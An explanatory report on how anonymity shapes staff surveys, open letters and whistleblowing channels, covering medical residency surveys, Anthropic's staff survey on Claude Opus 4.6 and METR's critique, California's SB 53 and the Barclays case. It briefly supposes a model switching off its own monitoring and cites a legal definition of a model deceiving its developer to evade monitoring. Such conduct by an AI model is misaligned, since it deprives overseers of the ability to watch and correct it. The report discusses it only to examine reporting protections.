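Outside contractors run the NHS Staff Survey for employers in England's National Health Service, and a separate coordination centre publishes the results. NHS England, which oversees the service, used the company IQVIA to survey its own staff in 2025, and 66% completed the survey (NHS England, 2026).

The NHS also uses group size to decide whom employers must survey. "Bank" workers, who cover shifts as needed, have their own version of the survey. The NHS Staff Survey's *Guidance for Contractors 2025* (2025) makes this version compulsory only for NHS organisations with at least 200 eligible bank workers, so an organisation with 150 can choose not to survey them.

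The US government, by contrast, has moved away from outside administration. For about 20 years its human resources agency, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), ran the Federal Employee Viewpoint Survey for the whole government. OPM cancelled the 2025 survey (Federal News Network, 2025). In July 2026 its director told agencies to survey their own staff from that year on, so the employer now collects the answers (Kupor, 2026, *Annual Employee Survey Administration Requirements*).

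The Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that campaigns for better government, objected in *OPM Dismantles Centralized Federal Employee Survey, Abandoning Workplace Accountability and Transparency* (2026) that the change weakens accountability. Some comparison between agencies will still be possible because every agency has to ask the same ten questions, including whether staff can report a suspected violation of the law "without fear of reprisal".

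OPM's *Employee Survey Playbook* (2026) tells agencies to hide the results of any group with fewer than ten respondents, and recommends a higher minimum where a combination of personal details could identify someone. But it also advises agencies to take each person's work unit from personnel records where feasible, and acknowledges that a survey which does this can't be anonymous.

The minimum of ten also applies only to reports. Within 90 days of the survey, each agency must send OPM a file with one row per respondent, which OPM passes on to the White House budget office. Each row contains a respondent identifier, a code for the work unit or organisation, and the answers to the ten questions. If the agency surveyed individual work units, it also sends a key to the codes. The agency must first remove personal information, but someone with the file could still see how every respondent in a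 small unit answered the question about reprisals. OPM requires agencies to tell staff that it will receive their individual records.

The Playbook has no rule for written comments. Agencies don't have to send OPM anything beyond the ten standard answers, so comments can stay with the employer, whose managers are the most likely to recognise the author.

### Applying the rules to nine replies from twelve people

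The table applies these rules to a team of twelve in which nine people reply. It also includes a survey of federal staff that the Partnership for Public Service runs itself. The Partnership's *Data Dashboard* gives the minimum for that survey.

| Survey | Smallest group reported | Response rate required | What it would publish about the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACGME | 4 people invited | 70% | A full report |
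| GMC | 3 trainees | None stated | Multiple-choice results |
| US federal agencies | 10 respondents | None | Nothing, though nine individual records may go to OPM with the team's code |
| Partnership for Public Service | 30 respondents | None stated | Nothing |

The minimums range from three to thirty, and none of the organisations cites evidence that its number makes people more candid. The minimums seem to differ because the organisations need the results for different purposes. A medical regulator has to judge even the smallest programmes, so it can't use a minimum of thirty. The Partnership compares whole agencies and their main divisions, so it loses little by leaving out small units.

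Nine replies is also within one reply of two of the cut-offs. It is the smallest number that meets ACGME's 70% requirement in a group of twelve. With eight, the programme would get no report, and the shortfall would count against it. Under the federal rule, a tenth reply would make the team's results visible.

The two rules therefore give managers different incentives. A federal manager who expects a bad result has no reason to encourage replies, because the result stays out of the reports if three people in a unit of twelve don't reply. An ACGME programme director has a strong reason to get everyone to reply, which makes it harder to hide a problem but may pressure trainees who would rather stay silent. An AI company that adopted a minimum of ten responses without a required response rate would give managers of small teams the same incentive as the federal manager.

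### Whether trainees answer truthfully

A high response rate is of limited use if people don't answer truthfully. In *Is the Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME) Resident/Fellow survey* (2010), researchers asked American surgical residents how they had answered ACGME's survey. Of the 965 who replied, 14% admitted they hadn't answered truthfully, 17% said someone had instructed them how to answer, and 19% had trouble understanding the questions.

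Only 13.2% of surgical residents took part, so the true share who answered untruthfully could be anywhere from about 2% to 89%, depending on how many of the rest did so. The researchers also didn't report why residents had lied. Residents had a reason to protect their programme, because the possible consequences for it ranged from a warning letter to the loss of accreditation.

Byrne, Loo and Giang, in *Duty Hour Reporting* (2015), did ask for reasons, though about a different kind of dishonesty. ACGME limits how many hours residents can work, and residents report their hours. In an anonymous survey of residents at Loma Linda University in California, which had a response rate of 88%, 128 of 549 (23%) admitted to falsifying these reports at least occasionally. Of these, 124 gave their main reason:

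| Main reason | Residents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The programme would be in trouble with ACGME | 51 | 41% |
| Fear of punishment | 34 | 27% |
| Pressure from a supervisor | 9 | 7% |
| The programme would be in trouble with the administration | 9 | 7% |
| Other | 21 | 17% |

Nearly half (48%) were mainly protecting their programme, and 27% were mainly protecting themselves. Better anonymity could help the second group, because a supervisor can't punish someone without knowing who reported the extra hours, but it wouldn't help the first, because an honest report harms the programme whoever makes it. The questionnaire didn't list fear of being identified as a reason, so fear of punishment is only the closest match.

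Members of an AI safety team may face a similar conflict. They may welcome a bad result if they expect it to delay a release. But if they expect it to give management a reason to break up their team, they may say that everything is fine, even in a perfectly anonymous survey. A company can reduce this fear only by changing what it does with the results.

Who runs a survey also seems to affect the answers. *Threats to Reliability and Validity With Resident Wellness Surveying Efforts* (Appelbaum et al., 2019) compared two anonymous surveys of largely the same residents in 18 programmes at one university hospital. Both used the same ten questions about wellbeing, scored from 1 to 5. The average was 4.08 on the survey by the Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME) and 3.69 on an internal survey intended to improve the programmes. The ACGME result was higher in 15 of the 18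 programmes.

Non-response alone can't easily explain the gap. About 27% of residents skipped the internal survey, but even if all of them had given the top score on every question, its average would have risen only to about 4.05. Residents may have been reluctant to look unhappy to ACGME, which accredits their programme, although it told them it wouldn't use these answers for accreditation.

ACGME also asked earlier in the year, changed the wording of one answer option and let residents mark two questions "not applicable". Appelbaum and colleagues think differences in format and answer options are the most likely explanation for the gap in results. Their comparison shows that two anonymous surveys of the same people can produce very different results, but it doesn't show which survey is accurate.

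Evidence from the Netherlands suggests that trainees aren't always afraid to criticise their departments. In *Reliability of residents’ assessments of their postgraduate medical education learning environment*, Brand, Rosingh and colleagues (2019) found that doctors who were leaving two teaching hospitals were no more critical than those who still depended on their supervisors, contrary to what the team had expected. Across 39 programmes, current residents graded their departments 8.00 out of 10 on average, and leaving residents 8.07.

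The researchers also expected a larger gap between current and leaving residents in small departments, where supervisors can more easily guess who said what. In the 23 departments with fewer than five residents, current residents gave an average grade of 8.13 and leaving residents 8.07. The 0.06 difference is in the expected direction but far too small to matter. In larger departments, leaving residents were slightly more positive than current ones.

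These doctors may have felt safe. Brand and colleagues point out that Dutch hospitals have committees that supervise the quality of training, which may make residents more willing to be honest. Leavers may also have held back if they hoped to return or needed a reference. Grading a department's atmosphere is also less risky than accusing a supervisor of endangering patients.

None of these studies can show whether a minimum of three, four or ten made anyone more candid, because none of them varied the minimum while keeping everything else the same. The American and Dutch surveys also differ in who asks, what they ask and what happens after a bad result. A regulator could test the effect by telling randomly chosen programmes that it will report results only for groups of at least ten and the others that the minimum is four, then comparing the answers. None of these bodies appears to have tried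 this.

### How much an average hides

With a higher minimum, more units are reported only as part of an average for the whole organisation. This hides more when the units differ more. Byrne and colleagues, for example, published the share of residents who falsified their hours in the six programmes where that share was highest.

| Programme | Falsified hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Neurology | 7 of 12 | 58% |
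| General surgery | 17 of 30 | 57% |
| Internal medicine | 30 of 73 | 41% |
| Orthopaedic surgery | 9 of 23 | 39% |
| Obstetrics and gynaecology | 9 of 30 | 30% |
| Paediatrics | 17 of 58 | 29% |
| All others combined | 39 of 323 | 12% |
| All residents | 128 of 549 | 23% |

The overall figure of 23% does not describe the neurology programme or most of the others. If all twelve neurology residents had reported their hours honestly, the overall figure would have been 22%, a difference too small to notice.

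Falsified hours show how widely units under one employer can differ on something that staff have reason to hide. But they don't measure safety climate, the term hospital researchers use for staff's shared view of how seriously their workplace takes safety.

Some of the variation is probably due to chance, especially in small programmes. If every resident had a 23% chance of falsifying hours, seven or more residents in a programme of twelve would do so about 1% of the time. The university sponsored 48 programmes, so one such result wouldn't be very surprising. General surgery's 17 out of 30 is much harder to explain by chance, because its probability on the same assumption is less than one in 10,000.

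Chance may also explain part of the variation between the Dutch departments. Average grades from current residents varied more among small departments (a standard deviation of 0.58 points) than among large ones (0.34). Small departments may differ more in quality, but an average of three or four people's grades would vary more even if all the departments were equally good. If one safety team scores well below another, a board therefore has reason to look more closely, but the gap doesn't prove that the team is worse off.

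National averages also hide differences. In its 2025 survey, the GMC asked British trainees whether they had felt hesitant about escalating a patient's care, which usually means calling in someone more senior. 21% said they had at least once in the past year, but the figure was nearly a third in specialties such as surgery and emergency medicine (GMC, 2025). Even those figures combine many hospitals, so some departments could have much higher rates.

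Pooling can also leave an organisation unable to tell where a serious problem is. *Evaluation of medical physics resident well‐being and satisfaction across multiple residency programs* describes a joint survey of several small programmes for hospital physicists. Three respondents, or 7%, reported discrimination or harassment in their programme and said they weren't treated fairly. They didn't name their programme or leave comments. The average scores on these two questions were still among the best in the survey.

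The complaints could have come from any of the programmes, so all of them responded. Each programme director met individually with every resident in their programme, and the faculty held group meetings. Inviting everyone avoided singling anyone out, but residents were still being asked to describe mistreatment to the person in charge of their programme. None of the directors learned anything more.

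## Surveys and open letters of AI company staff

Anthropic has published results from several surveys of its staff about what its AI models can do. These surveys didn't cover whether people feel able to raise concerns, but the one behind its February 2026 risk report is a useful example of a small survey in which the company knew who gave each answer. Sixteen people responded, and a judgement about safety depended on the result.

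### Sixteen answers about Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's safety policy at the time required extra precautions once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level (L4) researcher at the company. Automated tests had shown that earlier models fell short of this, but Claude Opus 4.6 did so well on most of them that they were no longer useful for this judgement. Anthropic therefore based its judgement in the model's system card, the safety document published with a release, mainly on a survey of sixteen technical staff.

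Sixteen people answered the survey's question about whether there was more than a 50% chance that the model could be made to replace an L4 researcher within three months, if engineers improved the tools and software around it. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do it. Five of the sixteen (31%) therefore gave an answer that implied higher risk.

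Anthropic says it contacted all five directly because several had given other answers that didn't seem to fit, such as that the model probably couldn't manage week-long tasks even with human help, or that it had raised their productivity very little. After talking to them, Anthropic concluded that each had either judged an easier or different threshold or thought less of the model on reflection. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives only the final result, that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

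METR reported in its May 2026 *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that this was not accurate. One of the five never directly answered the threshold question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". In its original review, METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as negative. METR dropped the objection from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the wording. With sixteen respondents, that one answer accounts for six percentage points.

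METR considered two other problems more serious than the follow-up. One was the set of answer options, the lowest of which was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". The result would have been the same whether all sixteen respondents put the chance at 40% or at 1%, yet Anthropic used the result to support a conclusion that the risk was very low. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1% or letting people enter any percentage.

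The other question was whether staff can judge such things at all. METR had found in earlier experiments that people are poor judges of how much AI helps them, and it was especially sceptical of their opinions about what better tools could enable a model to do when they had hardly used that model. Anthropic had deliberately included people in infrastructure and maintenance roles, because heavy users might do work that is unusually easy to automate, but it acknowledged that people with little experience of a model can't have an informed opinion of it.

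The same respondents estimated that the model had raised their productivity by between 30% and 700%, with a mean of 152% and a median of 100%. If only one of the sixteen answered 700%, removing that answer would lower the mean to about 115%. Estimates can also depend on what people have read. When METR (2026) surveyed technical workers about how much AI had increased the value of their work, METR's own staff gave the lowest figures of any group, perhaps because they knew about its earlier findings.

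METR rated the sample size and the framing as minor issues. The survey had "ASL 4", Anthropic's name for a stricter level of safeguards, in its title, and its first line described staff's answers as a main input on "ruling out or in" that level. The key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this framing could have encouraged people to understate what the model could do, and recommended more neutral wording and a larger sample.

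### Following up with only some respondents

METR also rated the follow-up as a minor issue. It was concerned that people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. It had no reason to expect that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, although it had seen only summaries of the conversations. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher quoted in Zvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, was more critical and saw a clear potential for groupthink and social pressure in the survey as a whole.

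Contacting only the people who gave a particular answer can bias a survey's result even if nobody pressures them to change it. Suppose four of sixteen people think a model is close to replacing researchers. Two of them misread the question and answer "unlikely", while three of the other twelve misread it and answer "likely". The first count of "likely" answers is five. If the company contacts only those five, three correct themselves and the count falls to two. If it contacts all sixteen, all five who misread the question correct their answers and the count is four.

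The follow-up was still useful, because if Anthropic is right about why the five answered as they did, an anonymous survey would have left it with a misleading 31% and no way to discover the error. An anonymous online form can prevent some of these mistakes by flagging conflicting answers before the respondent submits them, but it can't detect a consistent misunderstanding of the whole survey.

The same procedure would be much harder to defend for a question about safety sentiment. If a company asks twelve people whether they are comfortable raising concerns and then messages only the three who said no, it confirms to those three that it knows who they are. Some may then say they misread the question because that is the easiest way to end the conversation. If all three do, the company could report that all twelve were comfortable, and nobody outside could tell whether the three had really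 misread the question or had changed their answers under pressure.

METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model rather than on the survey, and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's original evidence alone.

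### Later surveys at Anthropic

Anthropic surveyed 130 employees in March 2026, and their median estimate was that its next model, Claude Mythos Preview, had increased their output fourfold. The Decoder reports that Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. A sample of 130 makes the median much less sensitive to any one person, but it does not correct for a tendency to overestimate that most respondents share.

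Anthropic repeated the question about replacing an L4 researcher for its decision about Mythos Preview. It reports in the April 2026 system card that one of eighteen respondents thought the model could already do this and that four thought it had a 50% chance of doing so after three months of improvements. It is unclear whether the four include the one. This time Anthropic did not follow up with respondents, though it suspected the numbers would have fallen if it had.

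| Model | Respondents | First answered that replacement was possible or likely | After follow-up | Use in the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 16 | 5 (31%) | 0, with one person not answering directly | Main evidence |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 18 | 4 or 5 (22% or 28%) | No follow-up | Supporting evidence |
| Opus 5, July 2026 | No survey cited | – | – | None |

The first answers were slightly lower for Mythos Preview, the more capable model, but a change that small could come from one person or from asking different people. The headline results alone would suggest that opinion had shifted from nobody to more than a fifth of respondents.

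METR had sent Anthropic a draft list of its objections on March 25, so the objections may have influenced the change in method, although Anthropic doesn't mention them. Anthropic gave the survey less weight rather than adopting a much larger sample. Its main reason for concluding that Mythos Preview fell short was that staff had used the model extensively and it did not seem close to replacing them. One person, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, made the judgement, drawing on conversations with employees.

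When Anthropic released Opus 5 in July 2026, it cited no such survey in its reasoning on this threshold. It relied on daily use, test scores and internal measures of how much AI speeds up research. These measures include productivity estimates, but Anthropic publishes little about them for competitive reasons. Given METR's criticisms, it is reasonable to rely less on sixteen opinions. But the Opus 4.6 system card let readers see that five people had at first disagreed with the majority. A statement that the model "does not seem close" to replacing researchers does not show whether anyone disagreed.

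### What an outside administrator can hide

Under third-party administration, an organisation other than the employer collects and holds the individual answers. This would have prevented Anthropic from messaging the five people unless that organisation had agreed to pass on their names. It also keeps the raw file and any list of who has replied away from managers and the employer's IT staff.

An outsider can't hide everything, because some information reaches the employer by other routes.

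| Information | Who can learn it if the employer runs the survey | Who can learn it if an outsider does |
|---|---|---|
| Who gave which answer, if a record links them | Anyone with access to the employer's file | The outsider, and the employer if the contract allows |
| A small team's average | Everyone who gets the report | Everyone who gets the report |
| Distinctive facts in a comment | Everyone who reads the comments | The same people, if the outsider passes the facts on |
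| That someone opened the survey on a work laptop | The employer, if it logs web traffic | The employer, if it logs web traffic |

Readers can subtract one published average from another no matter who publishes them. An outside organization running the survey must therefore apply the same rules on group size and suppression as the employer would. It must also resist customers' requests for further breakdowns, which may be difficult when the employer is paying.

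The contract matters as much as the software because it determines whether the employer can later request the raw answers, how long the outsider keeps them, who chooses the questions, and whether the outsider may publish a result that the employer dislikes. For its review, METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that let Anthropic redact sensitive information and, because the process was still a pilot, veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR hopes to limit such powers to redaction in future. If an employer had a similar veto over a staff survey, its staff could reasonably wonder whether a bad result would be published.

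A court can also order an outsider to hand over its records, just as it can order the employer to. The best protection is for the outsider never to record who gave which answers, or to delete that link on a fixed schedule. Once a legal demand arrives, it is normally too late to delete anything. But without the link, the outsider can't compare one person's answers from year to year or go back to someone whose comment turns out to be serious.

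Staff may trust an outsider no more than they trust their employer. If the results went to a regulator, a safety team might misreport its views to protect its employer, as some American medical residents misreported their hours to protect their programmes.

### The AI Whistleblower Initiative's survey

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that campaigns for better protection of AI employees, developed its 2026 survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it. The survey is open to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and doesn't involve the employers. The questions cover what concerns people could raise, what stops them from speaking up, how their company evaluates concerns and which channels they know of. The core survey takes about five minutes, and an optional extension takes another ten.

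AIWI has no contract with any employer that could limit what it publishes. It also tells respondents that it won't compare or rank companies, so they have less reason to make their employer look better or worse than it is. It asks them to use a personal device and a private network, because an employer may be able to monitor a work laptop.

Every question is optional, including the one about which company the respondent works for. Someone who skips that question is hidden among far more people, but AIWI then can't count their answers towards any company. The people with the most to fear are probably the most likely to skip it. For example, if twelve people from one company reply and the four who are afraid to raise concerns leave the employer blank, the company's results will show that none of eight respondents is afraid, when the true figure is four of twelve.

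A survey that anyone can open also has to guard against people who don't work at these companies. An employer's survey can rely on its personnel list, but AIWI has no such list and doesn't ask for names. It describes four checks:

- It recruits through specific routes, which give a first indication of where respondents work.
- It monitors metadata about how people complete the survey, and looks for inconsistent navigation.
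- It asks "trivial" questions whose answers only people inside these organisations would know.
- It removes conflicting answers that suggest someone is responding in bad faith.

The second check is hard to reconcile with the promise, elsewhere on AIWI's survey page, of "no metadata collection". AIWI may mean that it doesn't record internet addresses or device details but does look at completion times and the order in which people open pages. That would be a sensible distinction, and such data identifies people less easily than an internet address does. But a completion time is still metadata, and a respondent who has read both statements can't tell what AIWI keeps or for how long. AIWI could clear this up by listing the fields it records and the date it will delete each one.

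The first and third checks can also undo some of the protection of leaving the employer blank. If AIWI sends a different link to each company's staff, the link shows where a respondent works. A trivia question does the same if only one company's staff could answer it. The fewer people who know the answer, the better the question screens out outsiders, but the smaller the anonymity set becomes. If all 4,000 employees of a company know the answer, a correct reply leaves 4,000 candidates, but an outsider might know it too. If only the 40 people on one project know it, a correct reply is much better evidence that the respondent is real, but it leaves only 40 candidates.

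Removing conflicting answers carries a different risk. METR discarded 3% of respondents from its survey of technical workers because of anomalies. That is a small loss in a large sample, but among 30 employees of one company it would be about one person. Anthropic contacted people who had given conflicting answers and reported that they had misunderstood or changed their minds. AIWI cannot ask its respondents, so it can only keep such a response or delete it. If worried people are more likely to answer hurriedly or skip around the form, deletion could remove some of the most important responses. None of the four checks reliably stops a real employee from replying twice.

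AIWI also offers interviews and explains how to book one with an email alias. Adding "+survey" to a Gmail or Proton username, as it suggests, hides very little because the original username stays in the address. A researcher whose username contains their name would still reveal it. AIWI also mentions Apple's Hide My Email, which is much safer because it generates a random address.

AIWI plans to publish a report, but its survey page gives no results and no count of responses. When the results are published, readers won't be able to calculate a response rate, because nobody knows how many eligible people saw the invitation. People who want better protection for whistleblowers may also be more likely to answer a survey from an organisation that campaigns for it. The survey could still reveal kinds of obstacles that companies have missed, because even one credible account of a blocked concern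 is informative, but it will be a poor basis for estimating what percentage of staff face them.

### Anonymous signatures on open letters

Organisers of open letters by staff also have to prove that anonymous signers are real. The organisers of one such letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", deleted anonymous signers' details within 24 hours of verifying them. Such a signature is only confidential at first, because the organisers know who signed. It becomes anonymous when they delete the details, provided no copy survives elsewhere. If they verify signers through work email, for example, the employer's mail server may keep the message long after the organisers delete their copy.

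Once the organisers delete the names of anonymous signers, nobody can steal the names from them or obtain them with a court order. Deletion also makes the anonymous total impossible to audit, and a signer who comes back a week later could be counted twice. To prevent double counting, organisers could keep a scrambled code made from each email address and reject any address whose code is already on the list. An ordinary code would be unsafe, because an employer that obtained the list could run its staff directory through the same formula and look for matches. The organisers would have to mix in a secret key and destroy it when the letter closed.

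A later letter, "Pacing the Frontier", drew far more attention to the views of AI staff. It appeared on July 28, 2026, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow AI development deliberately (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Fortune). It did not ask any company to slow down immediately. The GitHub user akrolsmir saved the list of signers that day (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). The list has 1,134 entries, 867 named and 267 (24%) anonymous. The largest groups work at Anthropic (533), OpenAI (330), Google (191) and Meta (62).

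Anonymous signers are listed only by employer, which protects them well at a company with thousands of staff. Everyone who signed by name can be ruled out, however, so an anonymous signer is hidden among fewer people than the whole workforce. Anonymous entries are also mixed in with named ones. If the site adds signers in the order they sign, someone who knows when a colleague signed could look for an anonymous entry from the colleague's company near that point in the list.

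The 267 anonymous signers agreed with a public statement but didn't want their names on it, even though senior executives had signed. The signatures don't show why. Some may have feared their managers, while others may have wanted to avoid journalists, online abuse or trouble with a future employer.

### What a signature count leaves out

An open letter records only agreement. Someone who doesn't sign may disagree with it, but they may also not have seen it, dislike one sentence, think that letters achieve nothing, or avoid public statements on principle. According to Nolan, the list of signatories had grown to more than 1,200 names by July 29. That growth could have happened without anyone changing their mind, because people were still hearing about the letter.

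Not signing an open letter, like not replying to a survey, leaves a person's view unknown. Anthropic had more than 2,000 staff in December 2025, so its 533 signers were probably at most 27% of the workforce, and support among all staff could be anywhere from about a quarter to 100%. A survey answered by a quarter of staff would leave an equally wide range, but it could also record opposition.

Comparisons between companies are also unreliable. Google has a far larger workforce than Anthropic but had about a third as many signers. Staff at Google may be less worried, but most of them don't work on AI, and the letter may have circulated less widely there. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several of its co-founders signed, so an Anthropic employee who signed was agreeing with the head of the company. Any pressure employees felt there may have been to sign. The option to sign anonymously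 doesn't help someone under that pressure, because the letter has no way to record an anonymous "no".

The meaning of each signature is also uncertain. Nolan calls the letter careful and slightly vague, which probably helped it attract people with different views. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told her that the signers he had spoken to didn't want a pause but were concerned about how the technology was advancing. A researcher who thinks their employer is reckless could sign the same letter as an executive who thinks only competitors are reckless. A signature also doesn't show whether the signer feels able to raise a concern at work.

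In a small team, a public letter can also expose people who don't sign it by name. If eleven of twelve members of a safety team sign by name, everyone can see that the twelfth did not. That person may have signed anonymously, disagreed or been on holiday, and they can't prove which without giving up the privacy the anonymous option was meant to provide.

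## Anonymous reporting channels: laws, designs and failures

A report to a whistleblowing channel has to describe an event in enough detail for someone to check it, and often only a few people know those details. A survey answer, by contrast, can be as vague as "disagree", and signers of an open letter only endorse a text that someone else wrote.

Suppose two members of a safety team of twelve ran a test in which a model switched off its own monitoring, and their manager left this out of the summary for the board. If one of the two reports the omission, the manager has two suspects, or just one if the other tester helped write the summary. Rewording the report would disguise its style, but it would still have to mention the test.

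The researcher could instead write that "a safety summary left out an important result", which any of the twelve might have written, but an investigator would then have to check every test against every summary. Even if only the investigator reads the detailed version, the manager will know that someone reported the test as soon as the investigator asks for the September logs.

### California's SB 53

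*California SB 53* (2025) requires some AI companies to run an anonymous reporting channel. The requirement applies to companies that have trained, or intend to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. According to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research organisation LawAI, OpenAI was the only company publicly known to meet both conditions in January 2026.

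The channel is for "covered employees", whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include a death after a developer loses control of a model. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

A covered employee may use the channel to report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law's transparency rules. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The researcher who saw the model switch off its monitoring would have to judge whether that could lead to harm on this scale. LawAI worries that this requirement will deter reporting.

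The company must update the reporter every month on its investigation and its response. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. If a report accuses one of them, the company doesn't have to share it with that person, but the law doesn't expressly forbid it from doing so. Even if the company withholds the report, an accused chief executive may infer that it exists after receiving a shorter quarterly report than the rest of the board.

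### A small group of permitted users

LawAI considers the definition of a covered employee unclear. The definition could include a large share of the staff, such as everyone who works on information security, or only the members of a safety team who deal with catastrophic risks. LawAI expects that companies will probably be able to identify reporters, especially if they keep other staff out of the channel, and notes that the law doesn't explicitly bar companies from trying.

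If someone reports only that the next model is too dangerous to release, the anonymity set is everyone who can use the channel. That might be 4,000 people if the whole company can use it, 300 under a broad definition of covered employees and twelve under a narrow one. For the report about the September test, the set is close to two in all three cases. Opening the channel to the whole company still gives this report a little more protection, because it could then have come from an engineer who heard about the test from one of the two over lunch.

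A company that restricts its channel also needs some way to check who is eligible. The law requires companies to tell covered employees about their rights, either by displaying a notice at work or by writing to each of them every year and making sure they acknowledge it. A company that chooses to write needs a list of its covered employees, so it has a list of possible authors before anyone submits a report.

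### What monthly updates reveal

A company can give each anonymous reporter a case number and a password for an online inbox, where it can post updates on the case. Investigators can also use the inbox to ask follow-up questions, such as where the relevant logs are or who approved a summary. Many reports would be impossible to investigate without follow-up questions, which an unsigned letter doesn't allow.

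Each reply also reveals something about the reporter. Answering even an innocent question, such as "Were you in the meeting where the manager approved the summary?", can halve the number of people who might have written the report. Longer replies show more of the reporter's writing style. Each visit to the inbox can leave metadata, and a six-month investigation involves about six updates, so the reporter has to visit repeatedly. Reporters can protect themselves by using a personal device and refusing to answer questions that would identify them.

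If the company identifies an employee who reported anonymously, the law may not protect that employee. Covered employees can use the channel if they act in good faith, but the law protects them from retaliation only if they have "reasonable cause to believe" what they report. LawAI points out that an employee who reports in good faith but without reasonable cause has no claim under this part of the law. The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliation, which is trivial for a company with revenue of $500 million, but the employee can also sue for damages.

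In such a lawsuit, the employee has to show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished the employee even without the report. This favours the employee, but an anonymous reporter would first have to show that the company had worked out who wrote the report.

Staff can also report to California's attorney general, but LawAI notes that the law doesn't require this route to be anonymous or confidential. From 2027, the attorney general must produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about these cases, leaving out anything that would compromise an employee's confidentiality. If only two or three people use the route in a year, the report may contain little about their cases.

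In June 2024, before SB 53 existed, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them unnamed, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked for a "verifiably anonymous" process for reporting to the company's board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. SB 53 requires a process that reaches only the company, and it gives staff no way to verify that their reports are anonymous.

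### Barclays, 2016

On June 21, 2016, a director of the British bank Barclays received a letter signed "John Q. Public" from someone claiming to be a long-standing shareholder. It raised concerns about a recent recruit, how the bank had hired him, and how the chief executive, Jes Staley, had dealt with him at a previous employer. Three days later, Barclays' New York office received a second anonymous letter with similar concerns, supposedly from a group of employees. The bank's compliance department treated both letters as whistleblowing.

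The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises British banks, later investigated Staley's response. The table follows the account in the PRA's *Final Notice* (2018).

| Date in 2016 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 28 | Staley asked the bank's security department to identify the author of the first letter. |
| June 29 | Senior colleagues advised him not to, and the security department stopped. |
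| July 8 | Compliance told him that the allegations about hiring seemed unsubstantiated. He took this to mean that the letter no longer counted as whistleblowing. |
| July 11 | He told the security department that he had clearance to resume the search. |
| July 27 | Contacts in the United States supplied the date, time, place and cost of the postage. |
| August 2 | The security department tried to get video of the purchase. |
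| August 3 | It told Staley that it couldn't get the video and hadn't identified the author. |

The search nearly succeeded without any analysis of what the letter said. Staley had already guessed that the author was someone he and the recruit had worked with at a previous employer. The PRA criticised him for not recognising that Barclays employees might have written both letters.

Barclays had a policy of protecting anonymous whistleblowers, but the bank could try to identify the author of a report if the whistleblowing team found its allegations both false and malicious. In practice, the compliance department made that decision. Such an exception is risky because the person accused has the strongest reason to think a report is malicious. Staley thought the report was malicious, even though he believed some of the older allegations about the recruit were true.

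The PRA and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms behave, jointly fined Staley £642,430. After a discount for settling early, the fine was about 14% of his annual income. According to the FCA, he had failed to act with due skill, care and diligence but hadn't breached the requirement to act with integrity.

In December 2018, New York's financial regulator fined Barclays itself $15 million (BBC, *Barclays fined $15m for whistleblowing breach*). The regulator alleged that other top executives had also committed violations (Bloomberg Law, *Barclays Fined by New York After CEO Tried to Find Whistleblower*, 2018).

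The British regulators also required Barclays to report every year, until the end of 2020, any case in which it had tried to identify an anonymous whistleblower. SB 53 has no such requirement, but an AI company's board could adopt one. The temptation to identify a whistleblower is likely to be greater with an online channel. Staley needed outside contacts to find out when and where the letter's author had bought postage, but a company that runs its own web form may already have similar details in its server logs.

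### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

People who report safety problems in American aviation give their names, but to an agency that has no power over them. The system grew out of a crash in December 1974, when TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain while approaching Dulles Airport near Washington, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and survived. They told their employer, which warned its own pilots, but nobody warned TWA's pilots.

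The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, wanted a national system for sharing safety warnings and asked NASA to run it. NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* explains that pilots would have been reluctant to trust a system run by the agency that could punish them. NASA has run the system, called the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), since 1976.

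The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) and NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describe what happens to a report:

1. The reporter fills in a form with a detachable strip for their name and contact details.
2. Two analysts screen it within five working days. An analyst can phone the reporter to clarify what happened.
3. The analysts combine reports of the same event into one record.
4. They remove anything that could identify the people involved and return the strip to the reporter as a receipt, without keeping a copy.
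5. NASA destroys the original and publishes selected reports in a database without identifying details.

A report is therefore confidential while the analysts need to ask questions, and anonymous afterwards. The FAA says there has been no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management. By the end of 2023 the system had received more than two million reports, including 106,087 that year.

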